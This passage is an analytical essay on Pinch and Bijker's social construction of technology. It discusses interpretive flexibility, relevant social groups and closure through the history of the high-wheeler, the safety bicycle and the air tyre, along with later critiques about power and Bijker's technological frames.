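# Interpretive flexibility and closure in the social construction of technology

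## Where the theory came from and what it set out to explain

The social construction of technology, or SCOT, is an approach within the sociology and history of technology. Researchers who use it explain why a machine took the form it did, and why it caught on or died out, by studying the groups who built, bought, used or opposed it and what each group understood the machine to be. Pinch and Bijker (1984) set out the approach at length in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, published in the journal *Social Studies of Science*.

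Pinch and Bijker began by asking whether "because it worked" explains why a machine catches on and its rivals disappear. They thought it did not, because people have to agree roughly what a machine is for before they can agree that it works. In the case they knew best, the bicycle, riders, makers and bystanders disagreed for years about what the machine was for. On their view, a machine's success is what the historian has to explain, so "it worked" cannot be given as the cause.

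Trevor Pinch came to the question by studying disputes among physicists. Tosoni (2023), in *Trevor Pinch's legacy for media studies*, names the sociologist Harry Collins as his mentor, and Collins's way of studying scientific disputes is the model for much of the social construction of technology (SCOT). Wiebe Bijker brought case studies of technology. With two colleagues, J. Bonig and E. C. J. van Oost, he had studied the histories of six inventions, including the bicycle, and the three presented the results at a conference in Austria in September 1982. Pinch and Bijker acknowledged that Collins's programme had many studies behind it, while SCOT was "only in its early empirical stages".

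The article reached a wider audience three years later, when Bijker, Hughes and Pinch reprinted it in *The Social Construction of Technological Systems*, a collection of thirteen essays from quite different schools. According to Tosoni, those schools shared a wish to get past technological determinism (roughly, the view that technology follows its own course and society adjusts to it) and linear models of how technologies evolve.

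### The accounts they wanted to replace

Economists had done most of the research on innovation available to Pinch and Bijker. These economists studied the conditions for success, such as a firm's spending on research and development, the strength of its management, its marketing ability and the state of the wider economy, but left out the technology itself. Pinch and Bijker compared this to the early sociology of science, which so neglected the content of science that, they joked, scientists "might as well have produced meat pies".

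Models of innovation that leave out the contents of the technology describe only a series of stages. Pinch and Bijker's article reproduces a typical six-stage model, which starts with basic research and whose later stages include applied research, development and production. They complained that the number of stages in such models seems arbitrary. The link from basic research to technology was also disputed. Researchers on Project Hindsight, which the US Defense Department funded, found that most technological growth came from mission-oriented projects and engineering. In response, the National Science Foundation, which pays for a great deal of basic research, funded Project TRACES, whose researchers found that most technological development stemmed from basic research. Each finding suited the agency that funded it. Critics faulted both projects for lack of rigour, and Pinch and Bijker concluded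 only that the contribution of basic science probably varies a good deal from case to case.

Historians of technology did study the machines themselves, and Pinch and Bijker praised their craft but objected that they wrote mostly about successes. Pinch and Bijker cite a count by the historian John Staudenmaier, who reviewed his field's output in 1983. In 25 volumes of *Technology and Culture*, a leading journal of the subject, only 9 articles dealt with failed innovations. The figure is second-hand (they introduce it with "it has been claimed") and depends on what Staudenmaier took to be a failure. It also shows only what historians chose to write about, and finding out how they explained the successes requires looking at cases.

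Pinch and Bijker's case is Bakelite, the early synthetic plastic whose process Leo Baekeland published in 1909. Many histories of plastics begin with its admirable chemical properties and treat the industry's growth as a result of them. Pinch and Bijker found that for about ten years hardly anyone in the trade recognised it as the marvel it later became, and that the market prospects for synthetic plastics got worse during the First World War. Then in 1918 sellers dumped war stocks of phenol, one of Bakelite's ingredients, and manufacturers could keep the price low enough to compete with celluloid and similar materials. Pinch and Bijker say one can only speculate whether Bakelite would have become so prominent without the cheap phenol. They mainly wanted the example to show that the resin's qualities do not explain its success by themselves. A defender of the older histories could fairly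 reply that cheap phenol would have done nothing for a bad resin, but that reply already accepts their point.

They did find exceptions. David Noble, who wrote about numerically controlled machine tools from a Marxist standpoint, had studied one technology that succeeded and one that failed, and explained both in the same way. Pinch and Bijker wanted to make this a general rule, and the sociology of science already had such a rule.

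### The symmetry rule

The rule comes from David Bloor's "strong programme" for the sociology of knowledge, which Pinch and Bijker trace to a 1973 article. Bloor asked sociologists to be impartial about whether a belief is true, and to explain true and false beliefs symmetrically, by the same kinds of cause.

The standard illustration is the case of X-rays and N-rays. Physicists reported both around 1900, but only X-rays turned out to exist. Under Bloor's rule, a historian cannot explain belief in X-rays by the fact that they exist and belief in N-rays by wishful thinking or loyalty to a colleague. If loyalty, training and trust in instruments help to explain why some physicists accepted N-rays, the historian has to look for the same causes behind the acceptance of X-rays.

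Symmetry is a rule about method and does not imply that X-rays are imaginary. Pinch and Bijker go further when they say that sociologists seek the causes of acceptance and rejection in "the Social World rather than in the Natural World". A historian could follow the rule and still count what happened in the laboratory as a cause on both sides. X-rays left an image on a photographic plate for anyone who tried, while N-rays showed up only to certain observers. The cause is of the same kind in each case, though the outcome differs. The difference between the rule and the stronger claim matters more when the subject is machines, because a tyre that will not hold air is a problem for every group that rides on it.

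Technology also seemed to threaten the sociology of science. Michael Mulkay, a sociologist of science, had addressed the objection that because technology works, the science behind it must be true, and that true science needs no sociological explanation. He denied that technology is simply applied science. He also pointed out, following the philosopher Mario Bunge, that engineers can build successful devices on a theory that is partly or wholly false. Pinch and Bijker liked the first answer. They thought the second missed the point, because the truth of a theory is irrelevant to the sociology of belief in it, and because Mulkay's answer left the success of the device unexplained. They chose to treat successful machines as Bloor's followers treated accepted facts, which is why their article deals with "facts and artefacts" together.

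### The Empirical Programme of Relativism

Because symmetry only specifies what a researcher should avoid, Pinch and Bijker took their method from Collins's Empirical Programme of Relativism, which has three stages. The researcher first shows that a scientific finding is open to more than one interpretation. The researcher then asks what narrowed the options and ended the dispute, since scientists do usually reach a consensus. Finally, the researcher relates whatever ended the dispute to the wider society. In 1984 most current work was on the second stage, and nobody had completed the third for any contemporary science.

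Collins and his colleagues preferred to study controversies that were still under way, because scientists in the middle of one will tell an interviewer, in strong terms, why the other side is wrong. A few years later the disagreement is gone, and the published papers that historians rely on record little of it. Collins called the scientists most closely involved in a dispute its "core-set". A sociologist can follow this one small group through the first two stages, because the scientists whose dispute shows the flexibility are the same ones who later come to agree.

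Pinch's example of the first stage concerns the Sun. In 1975 Henry Hill, a physicist at the University of Arizona, made measurements that seemed to show the Sun oscillating at several frequencies. Other groups looked for the oscillations using a variety of techniques, and by 1978 six of them had reported finding nothing at Hill's frequencies. When Pinch and Bijker wrote, solar physicists seemed to be coming to agree that the oscillations Hill had reported did not exist.

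Hill replied that the six negative results could not be compared directly with his one positive result. The other groups had used different techniques, and to compare their results with his they had to make theoretical assumptions about the physics of the photosphere, the Sun's visible surface. Hill rejected those assumptions. He argued that every group had measured correctly but that the theory connecting the measurements was wrong. With new assumptions, he could show why the other techniques would have missed his oscillations. One of the observers who had found nothing was not persuaded. He said that on very straightforward assumptions a big oscillation should have appeared in his data, and it had not. Collins had earlier described a similar impasse over Joseph Weber's claim to have detected gravitational waves, where the two sides could not agree on what counted as the same experiment.

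So an experimenter can hold out against six groups without calling any of their measurements wrong, but that does not make the two positions equally good. Hill had to add new assumptions about the photosphere to stay consistent, and Pinch and Bijker do not ask how much less plausible those assumptions made his position. They call the example "merely illustrative" and say that a convincing case would have to go through all the technical arguments. They also move rather quickly from arguing that nature does not "force the issue" to looking for social causes of the outcome. Evidence can fail to force an issue and still strongly favor one side, and six failures by different methods might be evidence of that sort.

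### The machines and the vocabulary

The argument about bicycles often returns to four designs. The boneshaker, of the 1860s, was a heavy two-wheeler with pedals fixed directly to the front wheel. The high-wheeler, which its riders called the Ordinary and which was later nicknamed the penny-farthing, kept the direct pedals and enlarged the wheel. Without gears, each turn of the pedals moved the rider forward by one circumference of the wheel, or about four and a half metres on the Rudge Ordinary of 1892, which had a 56-inch front wheel. At a given pedalling rate, the only way to go faster was to use a bigger wheel, and the rider sat almost directly above its centre. The safety bicycle, which replaced the high-wheeler, has two low wheels and a chain to the rear one. The chain lets the wheel turn more than once for each turn of the pedals, so a 28-inch wheel geared two to one covers the same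 ground as the Rudge. The air tyre, which most people associate with John Boyd Dunlop, was a hollow tube about two inches across that the rider filled with a small pump. Makers in the 1880s sold several other designs alongside these, so the bicycle's development was less orderly than this list suggests.

In SCOT, a *relevant social group* is a set of people or organisations who attach the same meanings to a machine. It may be an army, a company or an unorganised crowd, and its members need not use the machine. The villagers who jeered at cyclists and pushed sticks into their wheels count as a group because the bicycle meant something to them. If members of a supposed group turn out to see the machine differently, the researcher splits the group. Groups matter because, for Pinch and Bijker, a machine has a "problem" only when some group sees it as one.

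*Interpretive flexibility*, which Pinch and Bijker spell "interpretative", means that groups can understand the same machine in different ways and that engineers can design it in more than one way. Few people would dispute the first claim. The second is more ambitious, because Pinch and Bijker deny that there is a single best way to design a machine.

*Closure* is the end of a dispute over a machine. It happens when the groups concerned see the machine's problems as solved, or no longer see any problems, whether or not anyone has solved them in the engineer's sense. Pinch and Bijker describe two routes to it. In *rhetorical closure*, a claim or result ends the argument by persuading outsiders more than specialists. In *closure by redefinition of the problem*, the machine is accepted as the solution to a different problem from the one people had been arguing about. *Stabilization* is the slower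 process by which people come to take one form of a machine for granted. It is a matter of degree, and researchers have to gauge it separately for each group.

These terms follow Collins's first two stages closely. For the third, the link to the wider society, Pinch and Bijker could do little more than hope that relevant social groups would provide it, and they called such studies the most daunting to carry out. The scheme also fit machines less neatly than science. Collins could often follow a single core-set from dispute to agreement. Someone who studies the bicycle has to keep track of manufacturers, racing men, women, elderly riders and people who hated it on sight, and a design that one group took for granted could still be in dispute for another.

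## How groups of riders led to different bicycles

Bicycle buyers in the 1880s could choose between machines that looked very different. Alongside the high-wheeler, makers had brought out the Xtraordinary (1878), the Facile (1879) and the Club Safety (1885), which Pinch and Bijker class together as "safety ordinaries". Lawson's Bicyclette of 1879 had a fairly low front wheel and a chain to the rear one, and Pinch and Bijker call it ugly and "crocodile-like". They note that some of the safety ordinaries went into commercial production, while the Bicyclette was a commercial failure. They therefore argue that the modern view of the Bicyclette as the obvious ancestor of today's bicycle, and of the safety ordinaries as amusing dead ends, gets the period wrong.

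They describe the development of a machine as an alternation of variation and selection. Makers produce variants, some of which survive while others die out. To explain why, they first identify particular people, then look at the problems each variant solved or caused for those people at a particular moment.

### From groups to problems to designs

The researcher begins by asking who attached any meaning to the bicycle. Riders and buyers did, and so did the villagers who attacked cyclists. Pinch and Bijker take their evidence about the villagers from the Reverend L. Meadows White, who wrote a book about touring by bicycle. He reported that people threw stones at him and caps into his machinery, especially when he rode through a village just after school had closed. Pinch and Bijker do not comment on the school, but the timing suggests that some of their "anti-cyclists" were children having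 fun, who may have had little in common with adults who wanted bicycles off the road.

The researcher then checks whether everyone in a provisional group sees the machine in the same way. Pinch and Bijker use women as their example of a group that has to be separated from cyclists in general. Respectable people did not expect a woman to ride a high-wheeler. In 1885 a magazine columnist told a young lady that riding a bicycle was not in itself sinful, and might be excusable if she had no other way of getting to church on a Sunday. The tricycle was the acceptable machine for a woman. Pinch and Bijker add that such a split is not always useful, and that they would not expect to need a separate group of women users for fluorescent lamps, for example.

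The researcher then describes each group in enough detail to say what purpose the machine served for its members. Pinch and Bijker want this detail in place of "worn-out, general statements" about consumers and producers. They describe high-wheeler riders as "young men of means and nerve", who might be clerks, schoolmasters or dons, and who rode mainly for sport. They quote the *Daily Telegraph*, which praised bicycling as a healthy and manly pursuit.

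After identifying the groups, the researcher lists the problems each group had with the machine and the solutions people proposed for each problem. Solutions can be social as well as mechanical. If a woman in a skirt cannot ride a high-wheeler, a maker can build a different bicycle, or people can come to accept women in trousers. Courts can also settle some disputes. Rival solutions to the same problem, such as low-wheeled bicycles and safer high-wheelers, often led to patent lawsuits.

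The table below applies these steps to the groups that Pinch and Bijker discuss. The engineers have two rows because they disagreed with one another.

| Group | What the bicycle was to them | Problem | Solution or design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young sporting men | A fast machine for sport | Going faster | Larger front wheels, as on the Rudge Ordinary (1892) |
| Elderly men | A dangerous machine | Falls over the handlebar | Lower front wheel, saddle further back, sloping fork |
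| Women | A dangerous machine, and an improper one | Falls, dress, public disapproval | Tricycles; later, safety bicycles for women; a change in attitudes to dress |
| Anti-cyclists | Something to jeer at or attack | Cyclists on their roads | None that Pinch and Bijker trace |
| Engineers who favoured the air tyre | A machine that shook its rider | Vibration | Air tyres (other makers used springs) |
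| Engineers who opposed the air tyre | A machine that already slid sideways | Side-slip on muddy roads | Keep the air tyre off it |

### Two lines of design from one machine

Pinch and Bijker claim that different views of the high-wheeler, such as those of a schoolmaster of twenty-five and his grandfather, led makers to build different machines. On their account, the high-wheeler was two machines, a "macho machine" and an "unsafe machine". Designers who had the macho machine in mind made the front wheel even bigger, which led to the Rudge Ordinary of 1892. Designers who had the unsafe machine in mind lowered the front wheel, moved the saddle back and sloped the fork, and some put the small wheel in front. These changes led to the Xtraordinary and the Bicyclette.

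The safety changes mostly address one mechanical problem. Pinch and Bijker quote a former rider who explained that if the big wheel hit a brick or a large stone, the sudden stop usually threw the rider over the handlebar, because he sat almost directly above the centre of the wheel and the rest of the machine weighed so little. When a bicycle stops sharply, the rider and machine tend to rotate forward about the point where the front wheel meets the ground. If their combined centre of gravity is a height *h* above the ground and a distance *d* behind that point, the back wheel starts to lift when the deceleration exceeds *g* × *d*/*h*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity.

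If, for illustration, *d* is 30 cm and *h* is 1.5 m on a high-wheeler, the back wheel lifts when braking reaches a fifth of *g*, which is fairly gentle. If the centre of gravity is instead 1.1 m high and 60 cm back, the wheel lifts at more than half of *g*. A lower front wheel reduces *h*. Moving the saddle back increases *d*, as does sloping the fork, which puts the front wheel further forward.

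A much later case follows the same pattern. *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* (Rosen, 1993) describes how a small group of riders in Marin County, California, raced old Schwinn children's bicycles down Mount Tamalpais in the 1970s. When some of them began building their own frames, they copied the Schwinn's long wheelbase of about 44 inches and its steering tube angle of 68 degrees. A typical road racing bicycle has a wheelbase of 38 inches and a steering tube angle of 73 or 74 degrees. The new bicycles were good for going fast downhill because the front wheel was well ahead of the rider, but on a climb the front wheel tended to lift, and it was hard to steer around obstacles. Riders in the American Northwest, who often had to get over small logs, found these bicycles impractical, and designers soon produced a steeper "Seattle style" for those riders.

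Rosen can identify who the downhill riders were and where they rode. Because they built the machine themselves, what they wanted is closely linked to what was made. The Victorian evidence is fairly good for the sportsmen but thin for everyone else.

Pinch and Bijker attribute the "unsafe" meaning to women and elderly men. They support this by quoting a man who says he was once an enthusiastic rider of the high-wheeler. His remark that only comparatively young and athletic men could manage it is good evidence that the machine was dangerous, but only indirect evidence of what women or old men thought.

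The evidence Pinch and Bijker quote about women's riding in the 1880s concerns propriety, as does a passage cited by Klein and Kleinman (2002) in *The Social Construction of Technology*. In it, the bicycle historian John Woodforde wrote that late Victorian propriety opposed women adopting "so masculine and revealing a posture". A woman who avoided the high-wheeler for that reason and an old man who feared breaking his wrist did not share a set of meanings, so by Pinch and Bijker's own rule they belong in separate groups.

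The dates also weaken Pinch and Bijker's claim that makers anticipated women as customers. The Xtraordinary appeared in 1878 and the Bicyclette in 1879, but Pinch and Bijker's evidence is a review of the 1890 Stanley Exhibition of Cycles, in which the reviewer noticed how many safety bicycles makers had adapted for ladies. The review supports a link between women riders and the bicycles of 1890, but it does little to show that anyone had women in mind in 1878. A maker thinking only of cautious men could have produced the two earlier machines.

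### What gearing does to the argument

According to Pinch and Bijker, the front wheel grew because sporting men wanted speed and, with direct pedals, makers could increase speed at a given pedalling rate only by enlarging the wheel. In one turn of the pedals, a bicycle travels π × *D* × *G*, where *D* is the diameter of the driven wheel and *G* is the number of times that wheel turns per pedal turn. Multiplying this distance by the pedalling rate gives the speed. On a high-wheeler *G* is always 1, but a maker can change it by using a chain and two sprockets of different sizes.

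| Driven wheel | Wheel turns per pedal turn | Distance per pedal turn | Speed at 80 pedal turns a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 inches, direct | 1 | 3.51 m | 16.9 km/h |
| 56 inches, direct (Rudge Ordinary) | 1 | 4.47 m | 21.4 km/h |
| 28 inches, geared | 2 | 4.47 m | 21.4 km/h |
| 70 inches, direct | 1 | 5.59 m | 26.8 km/h |
| 28 inches, geared | 2.5 | 5.59 m | 26.8 km/h |

Under direct drive, a smaller wheel is safer but slower. Cutting the wheel from 56 inches to 44 reduces the rider's speed by about a fifth at the same pedalling rate. Leg length limits how large the wheel can be. A rider sitting on top of the wheel has to reach the pedal at its lowest point, so his leg must span roughly the radius of the wheel plus the length of the crank. With a 14 cm crank, that is about 85 cm for the Rudge, which already requires a long leg, and more than a metre for a 70-inch wheel, which hardly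 anyone could ride. A geared 28-inch wheel reaches the same speed with the rider near the ground. With cranks of equal length, it also takes the same push on the pedals, apart from friction in the chain.

The claim that only a larger wheel gave more speed is true only for direct drive. Lawson had put a chain on the Bicyclette thirteen years before the 1892 Rudge, and Pinch and Bijker's own chart of variants includes a "Geared Facile". The Rudge's maker still chose a 56-inch wheel, when a geared wheel half that size could have covered the same distance with each turn of the pedals.

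Why they did so is an open question. Perhaps the riders liked being high up on a machine that took nerve, in which case "macho" is the right word and speed was only part of the appeal. Or the makers may have known how to build high-wheelers. Practical drawbacks of low bicycles may also have mattered. A chain may have wasted effort or broken, and small wheels shook their riders more, as a writer on the rear-driving safety complained at the time. Pinch and Bijker offer no evidence that would distinguish these explanations. The most useful evidence would show whether sporting men went on buying high-wheelers after low geared bicycles could match their speed. If they did, the high-wheeler meant more to them than speed.

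The social explanation is still partly right, because young men's taste for racing helped make the wheels grow. But speed and safety conflicted only as long as the pedals and the wheel turned together. Under direct drive, a larger wheel made the bicycle faster but also raised the rider, so a maker had to favour either the riders who wanted speed or those who wanted safety. With gearing, the two groups could disagree about what a bicycle was for and still ride much the same one. The split into two lines of design therefore depended on the drive mechanism as well as on the two groups.

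A defender of SCOT can answer that gearing alone did not achieve much. Lawson's Bicyclette had a chain in 1879 but failed commercially, which the formula cannot explain. This is a fair answer, but the Bicyclette may have had other faults, and one commercial failure is weak evidence about chains in general.

### Power and missing groups

Pinch and Bijker's scheme covers each group's meanings and problems but not its money or influence. Stewart Russell criticized this omission in 1986, in a reply in the journal that had published their article. Klein and Kleinman quote him as asking historians to explain both what groups think about a machine and "what they are able to do about it". Rosen applies the criticism to the bicycle. If the historian leaves out the social position of "women" and "young men of means", the two groups look like equals, which they clearly were not. Klein and Kleinman also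 report a similar criticism from the political theorist Langdon Winner, who argued in 1993 that SCOT rests on a pluralist picture of society. They develop his point, saying that the approach assumes that groups are equal and that every relevant group is present when people settle the design.

Woodforde's history of the bicycle, as Klein and Kleinman use it, contains plenty about money and position. Labourers could not afford some of the earliest bicycles, so makers had no reason to consult their wishes. The interest of wealthy riders gave makers room to experiment with designs. When magistrates, coroners and police officials took to cycling, the highway authorities felt they had to listen to complaints about the roads. In "young men of means and nerve", the means mattered at least as much as the nerve. (Klein and Kleinman, quoting what looks like the same sentence from Woodforde, have "verve".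 One of the two versions must be a slip, and "nerve" suits the macho machine rather better.)

The anti-cyclists in Pinch and Bijker's article present the same difficulty. Pinch and Bijker count them as a relevant group but don't trace any bicycle to their objections. Presumably the anti-cyclists had no influence over the makers, who lost nothing when people who would never buy a bicycle disliked it.

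Money alone does not explain which bicycle design lasted. Rich young men bought first and paid for the experiments, but the high-wheeler still disappeared. Perhaps a larger number of less wealthy buyers outweighed them. A historian who uses power as an explanation has to say what kind of power it was and how it affected what makers built. Otherwise, "power" explains as little as saying that a design succeeded because it worked.

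Groups that never appear in the record are harder to deal with. In his 1995 book, *Of Bicycles, Bakelites, and Bulbs*, Bijker recommends finding groups by "rolling a snowball", in which the researcher asks a few participants which groups mattered and builds up the full set from their answers. Klein and Kleinman point out that this method may miss people whom the participants ignored or kept out. They compare Bijker's two histories of the bicycle. The 1984 version, written with Pinch, relies mainly on two groups of potential customers. The 1995 version gives manufacturers a larger part and brings in Parliament, advertising and ideas about gender. Some growth is natural because a book has more room than an article, but a reader in 1984 could not have learned from the procedure that the manufacturers were missing.

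Klein and Kleinman's best example is one of Bijker's cases, the fluorescent lamp. Lamp manufacturers and electricity companies settled on a high-intensity daylight lamp, which kept people buying both bulbs and electricity. A proposed high-efficiency lamp would have let households use less power. Bijker mentions in passing that "the public was not informed". Klein and Kleinman wanted him to pursue the remark, because a few large companies can organise to protect their interests far more easily than many scattered households can. Robin Williams and David Edge, whom they cite, observe that the final consumer often has little more than a veto, the choice to buy a product or not. The veto has some value, since bicycle buyers used it on the Bicyclette, but it applies only to products that someone has already decided to make.

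Pinch and Bijker define a group by the meaning its members share, and then use that meaning to explain the design. This explanation is circular unless the researcher can describe the group in some other way. Rosen makes a related complaint about "women" and "elderly men", who together made up over half the adult population. Pinch and Bijker do not say how many of them cycled or which classes they came from.

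In the case Rosen studied, makers helped to create the groups of riders. Schwinn's 1992 brochure offered different frame angles for racing, sport, all-terrain and "cross" bicycles. Rosen argues that companies selling frames by type of rider were turning their customers into groups, such as "recreational cyclists", and building a market out of them. Victorian makers did some of this too. Woodforde describes riding schools, practice courses, instruction booklets and one firm's energetic advertising campaign. If makers teach people what to want from a bicycle, the explanation cannot start with riders' wishes, or at least not with those alone.

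### The replies, and Bijker's technological frame

Pinch and Bijker had partly protected themselves in 1984 by calling their model primarily heuristic, meant to bring relevant things to notice, and saying they did not want to force the evidence into it. In a note to their main diagram, they added that they had left out some groups for lack of space. Pinch went further in a 1996 review of the field, quoted by Klein and Kleinman. He accepted that critics who complained about the neglect of social structure and power "have a point", but denied that this was "an inherent limitation in the approach". He explained that early SCOT studies had concentrated on design and tended to avoid the wider influences on technology.

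Later work partly supports him. Rosen accepts that later studies by Bijker and by the historian Thomas Misa describe their groups in some detail. In 1996 Pinch and Ronald Kline published a study of cars in the rural United States. It describes how men, as the accepted technical experts, adapted cars into mobile sources of power, while women simply operated them. Klein and Kleinman welcome the attention to gender but object to the study's explanation that the rural movement against cars failed because the car's advantages became "all too clear cut". That is close to the kind of explanation Pinch and Bijker had set out to replace. Klein and Kleinman would have asked how well the movement was organised, what money it had, and how advertising and cheaper cars affected rural demand.

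Bijker's main addition to the theory is the *technological frame*, a term he was using by 1993 and developed in the 1995 book. A frame is what members of a group share when they deal with a technology, including their goals, theories, rules of thumb, ways of testing and examples of good design. It resembles what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called a paradigm. People who share a frame think of some solutions easily and hardly ever think of others.

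In Rosen's example, British frame builders traditionally brazed the tubes of a bicycle into lugs, which are metal sockets that factories mass-produce at a fixed angle. Changing the angle of the frame meant changing the settings on the lug-casting equipment, which was profitable only if a lot of people wanted that angle. Most mountain bikes came from Taiwan, where factories welded the tubes directly to each other and used computers to cut the design process from a few days to a few minutes. They could make short runs of many different frames. Faced with the same riders and problems, a British builder and a Taiwanese one would probably have offered quite different ranges of bicycle.

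The idea of a shared frame repairs part of the argument about the high-wheeler. It recognizes that makers' habits and skills, as well as riders' wishes, shaped the finished machine, and it suggests one reason why somebody was still building the Rudge in 1892. But a metal lug has a fixed angle, and casting equipment costs money to alter whatever anyone thinks about it, so some of what is attributed to a shared frame is simply the expense of changing equipment.

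Klein and Kleinman call the frame an important first step but think it falls short. Bijker says frames exist between the people involved with a technology, and they say he never considers how a frame draws on values that a whole society takes for granted. Victorian makers knew what counted as a decent posture without women telling them, because they had grown up with the same rules. Klein and Kleinman prefer to start from categories that earlier research has found useful, such as access to money and politics or how concentrated an industry is, and check each against the case. Bijker prefers the categories that people used at the time, to avoid reading the present back into the past. Klein and Kleinman reply that he already borrows economists' terms such as "oligopolistic market" when he needs them.

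The lamp case suggests that Bijker does need them. The lamp manufacturers gave way to the electricity companies because they knew they could not promote any kind of lighting without the companies' help. Bijker himself records this reason, which has little to do with how either group thought about lamps.

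## How the disputes over the safety bicycle and the air tyre ended

The lamp manufacturers gave way because they needed the electricity companies, but in their 1984 article Pinch and Bijker were more interested in disputes that end because people stop seeing a problem with the machine. They write that this kind of closure involves both the stabilization of the machine and the disappearance of its problems. Still, arguments can end before a design has stabilized. Racing men might stop arguing about a new tyre within a season, while a shopkeeper still has to explain to his customers what it is.

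### Counting the qualifications

To judge how stable a machine was at a given date, Pinch and Bijker borrowed an idea from Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar, who had studied how scientists write. Scientists drop the hedges from a statement as they come to accept it. They first write that some experiments are said to show that X exists, then that the experiments show it, and finally that X exists. Pinch and Bijker proposed a similar test for machines, which was to count the definitions, specifications and explanations that people add when they mention one. The fewer a group needs, the more stable the machine is for that group.

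Pinch and Bijker treat the invention of the safety bicycle, usually dated to 1884, as a process that took nineteen years, from 1879 to 1898. At the start, people saw a wide range of bicycles and tricycles, and nobody singled out one of them as "the safety bicycle". By the end, the phrase meant a low-wheeled bicycle with a chain to the rear wheel, a diamond frame of straight tubes, and air tyres. After 1898, people assumed these features and did not need to mention them.

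The article gives the two dates without any counts to support them, but its quotations from the trade journal *The Engineer* can be used for a rough test of the method. In February 1889, the journal's review of the annual Stanley Exhibition referred to "the rear-driving safety bicycle". The adjective was useful because some machines sold as safe had the pedals on the front wheel. A year later, the reviewer explained that air tyres were hollow, about two inches across and inflated with a small pump, which cyclists today would not need to be told. On this small sample, the safety bicycle was partly stable in 1889 and the air tyre hardly stable at all in 1890, which fits Pinch and Bijker's timetable.

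The 1890 review also shows a flaw in the measure. The reviewer wrote "rear-driving safeties" in a passage about side-slip, but simply "safeties" when he remarked on the number of machines for ladies. His idea of the bicycle presumably did not change between the two passages, and he added the adjective where the drive mattered to his point. Pinch and Bijker warn that the number of qualifications also depends on the kind of document, since a patent must include details that a handbook can omit. A fair count would follow one kind of document over many years, such as the catalogue of a single annual exhibition, but they did not attempt one.

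In their earlier study of six inventions, Bijker and his colleagues had split stabilization into *reification*, a machine's existence in the minds of a group, and *economic stabilization*, its having a market. The distinction is useful because a machine can be further along in one than in the other. In 1890 makers were already showing air tyres to buyers, although a trade journal still had to explain what they were. By 1892, when the Rudge Ordinary appeared as one of the last high-wheelers, any cyclist knew what a high-wheeler was, but fewer and fewer wanted one.

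The choice of 1879 as the starting point is odd. Pinch and Bijker had refused to treat Lawson's Bicyclette, which dates from that year, as the obvious ancestor of the modern bicycle, yet they begin the process with it. If nobody in 1879 could foresee the safety bicycle, only hindsight makes that year special, and 1878, when the Xtraordinary appeared, would do as well. The closing date is easier to defend, because a historian can look for the time when writers stopped specifying the details. Even so, makers were still marketing bicycles with sprung frames in 1896, two years before the process supposedly ended.

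### Closure by a persuasive claim

Pinch and Bijker took their idea of rhetorical closure from physics, where a "crucial" experiment or "definitive" proof can settle a question for the wider profession even though the specialists in the dispute know its weaknesses.

Their main example began in 1967, when the Princeton physicist Robert Dicke claimed that the Sun is oblate, or slightly wider at its equator than from pole to pole. The claim mattered for explaining the orbit of Mercury, whose closest point to the Sun moves a little further round each time. Once astronomers subtract the pull of the other planets, about 43 arcseconds of this movement a century remain that Newton's theory cannot explain. Einstein's general theory of relativity gives almost exactly that figure. But an oblate Sun would also turn Mercury's orbit, if a rapidly rotating core had caused the bulge. If the bulge accounted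 for, say, 3 of the 43 arcseconds, Einstein's theory would predict 3 too many, and a rival theory with a smaller prediction, such as the one Dicke had developed with Carl Brans, would fit better.

By 1974 physicists had published eighteen major theoretical papers against Dicke's result. Then Henry Hill, whose claim about solar oscillations other physicists later rejected, measured the Sun's shape himself. His result contradicted Dicke's and favoured Einstein. The scientific press covered it widely, and whenever the question came up later, physicists cited Hill to show that Dicke was wrong. According to Pinch and Bijker, nobody explored the possible loopholes in Hill's experiment, but his critics examined his work on oscillations closely.

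Pinch and Bijker add three shorter cases. An experiment by a physicist whom Collins calls "Quest" helped to discredit Joseph Weber's claim to have detected gravitational waves, although it was not sensitive enough to test his results. The physicist Luis Alvarez gave a talk that turned many colleagues against Paul Price's claim to have found a magnetic monopole, a particle with only one magnetic pole, though his arguments did not convince specialists. Physicists also used a proof by the mathematician John von Neumann to dismiss David Bohm's 1952 interpretation of quantum mechanics, and few of them checked whether the proof was sound. In 1966 John Bell showed that it rested on an assumption that a theory like Bohm's need not accept.

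The four cases differ more than their shared label suggests. Von Neumann's proof did mislead people. In the oblateness dispute, Pinch and Bijker do not show that the specialists doubted Hill's measurement, and the eighteen papers suggest that many of them already doubted Dicke. Physicists outside a dispute can rarely repeat the measurements, so they have to rely on results that others report. The label describes how confidence spreads from a few specialists to a whole profession, whether or not that confidence is deserved.

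Pinch and Bijker's example for machines is an 1880 advertisement in the *Illustrated London News* for the Facile, one of the "safety ordinaries". The advertiser asked bicyclists why they should risk their limbs and lives on high machines when a Facile with a 40-inch or 42-inch wheel gave "all the advantages of the other, together with almost absolute safety". Pinch and Bijker call the safety claim a rhetorical move, because engineers knew that the machine's height and the rider's forward position were dangerous.

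Pinch and Bijker introduce the advertisement for the Facile bicycle as an attempt to end the safety dispute around the high-wheeler by "simply claiming that the artefact was perfectly safe". But the advertiser was warning people off high machines and selling a lower one, and a lower wheel does reduce the risk of going over the handlebar. The Facile was therefore partly an engineering solution, which its maker oversold. The claim that it gave "all the advantages" of a high machine was bolder, because with direct pedals a 42-inch wheel covers 3.35 metres per turn of the pedals, three quarters of what a 56-inch wheel covers. Racing cyclists would have noticed the difference, which may be why the advertiser limited the claim to road work.

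Pinch and Bijker say only that someone tried to end the argument with the advertisement, and they give no sign that it succeeded. Makers were still bringing out new safety designs five years later, when the Club Safety appeared, so buyers presumably still worried about falling. The comparison with physics is also loose, because a physicist who reads about Hill's measurement cannot easily test it, while a man who buys a Facile finds out how safe it is by riding it. Advertising probably works better as closure when buyers cannot check the claim themselves.

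In a note, Pinch and Bijker more usefully recommend advertisements as evidence of how makers distinguished between groups of customers. The Facile's maker evidently aimed its advertisement at road riders who envied the men on high-wheelers but feared breaking a wrist. The advertisement is evidence about the market in 1880, whether or not it persuaded anybody.

### How the air tyre won over its opponents

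Dunlop, a veterinary surgeon, applied for his British patent in July 1888. He described a tyre for light vehicles on rough roads and paths, listing invalid chairs and ambulances alongside velocipedes. The tyre was meant to reduce vibration, which had become a pressing problem for cyclists with the arrival of low bicycles, because a small wheel follows dips in the road more closely than a big one does. At the Stanley Exhibition of 1889, nearly every firm showing a rear-driving safety had some device against vibration, usually springs in the frame, the saddle or the steering bar. The air tyre therefore began as one of several remedies for a problem that only some riders had.

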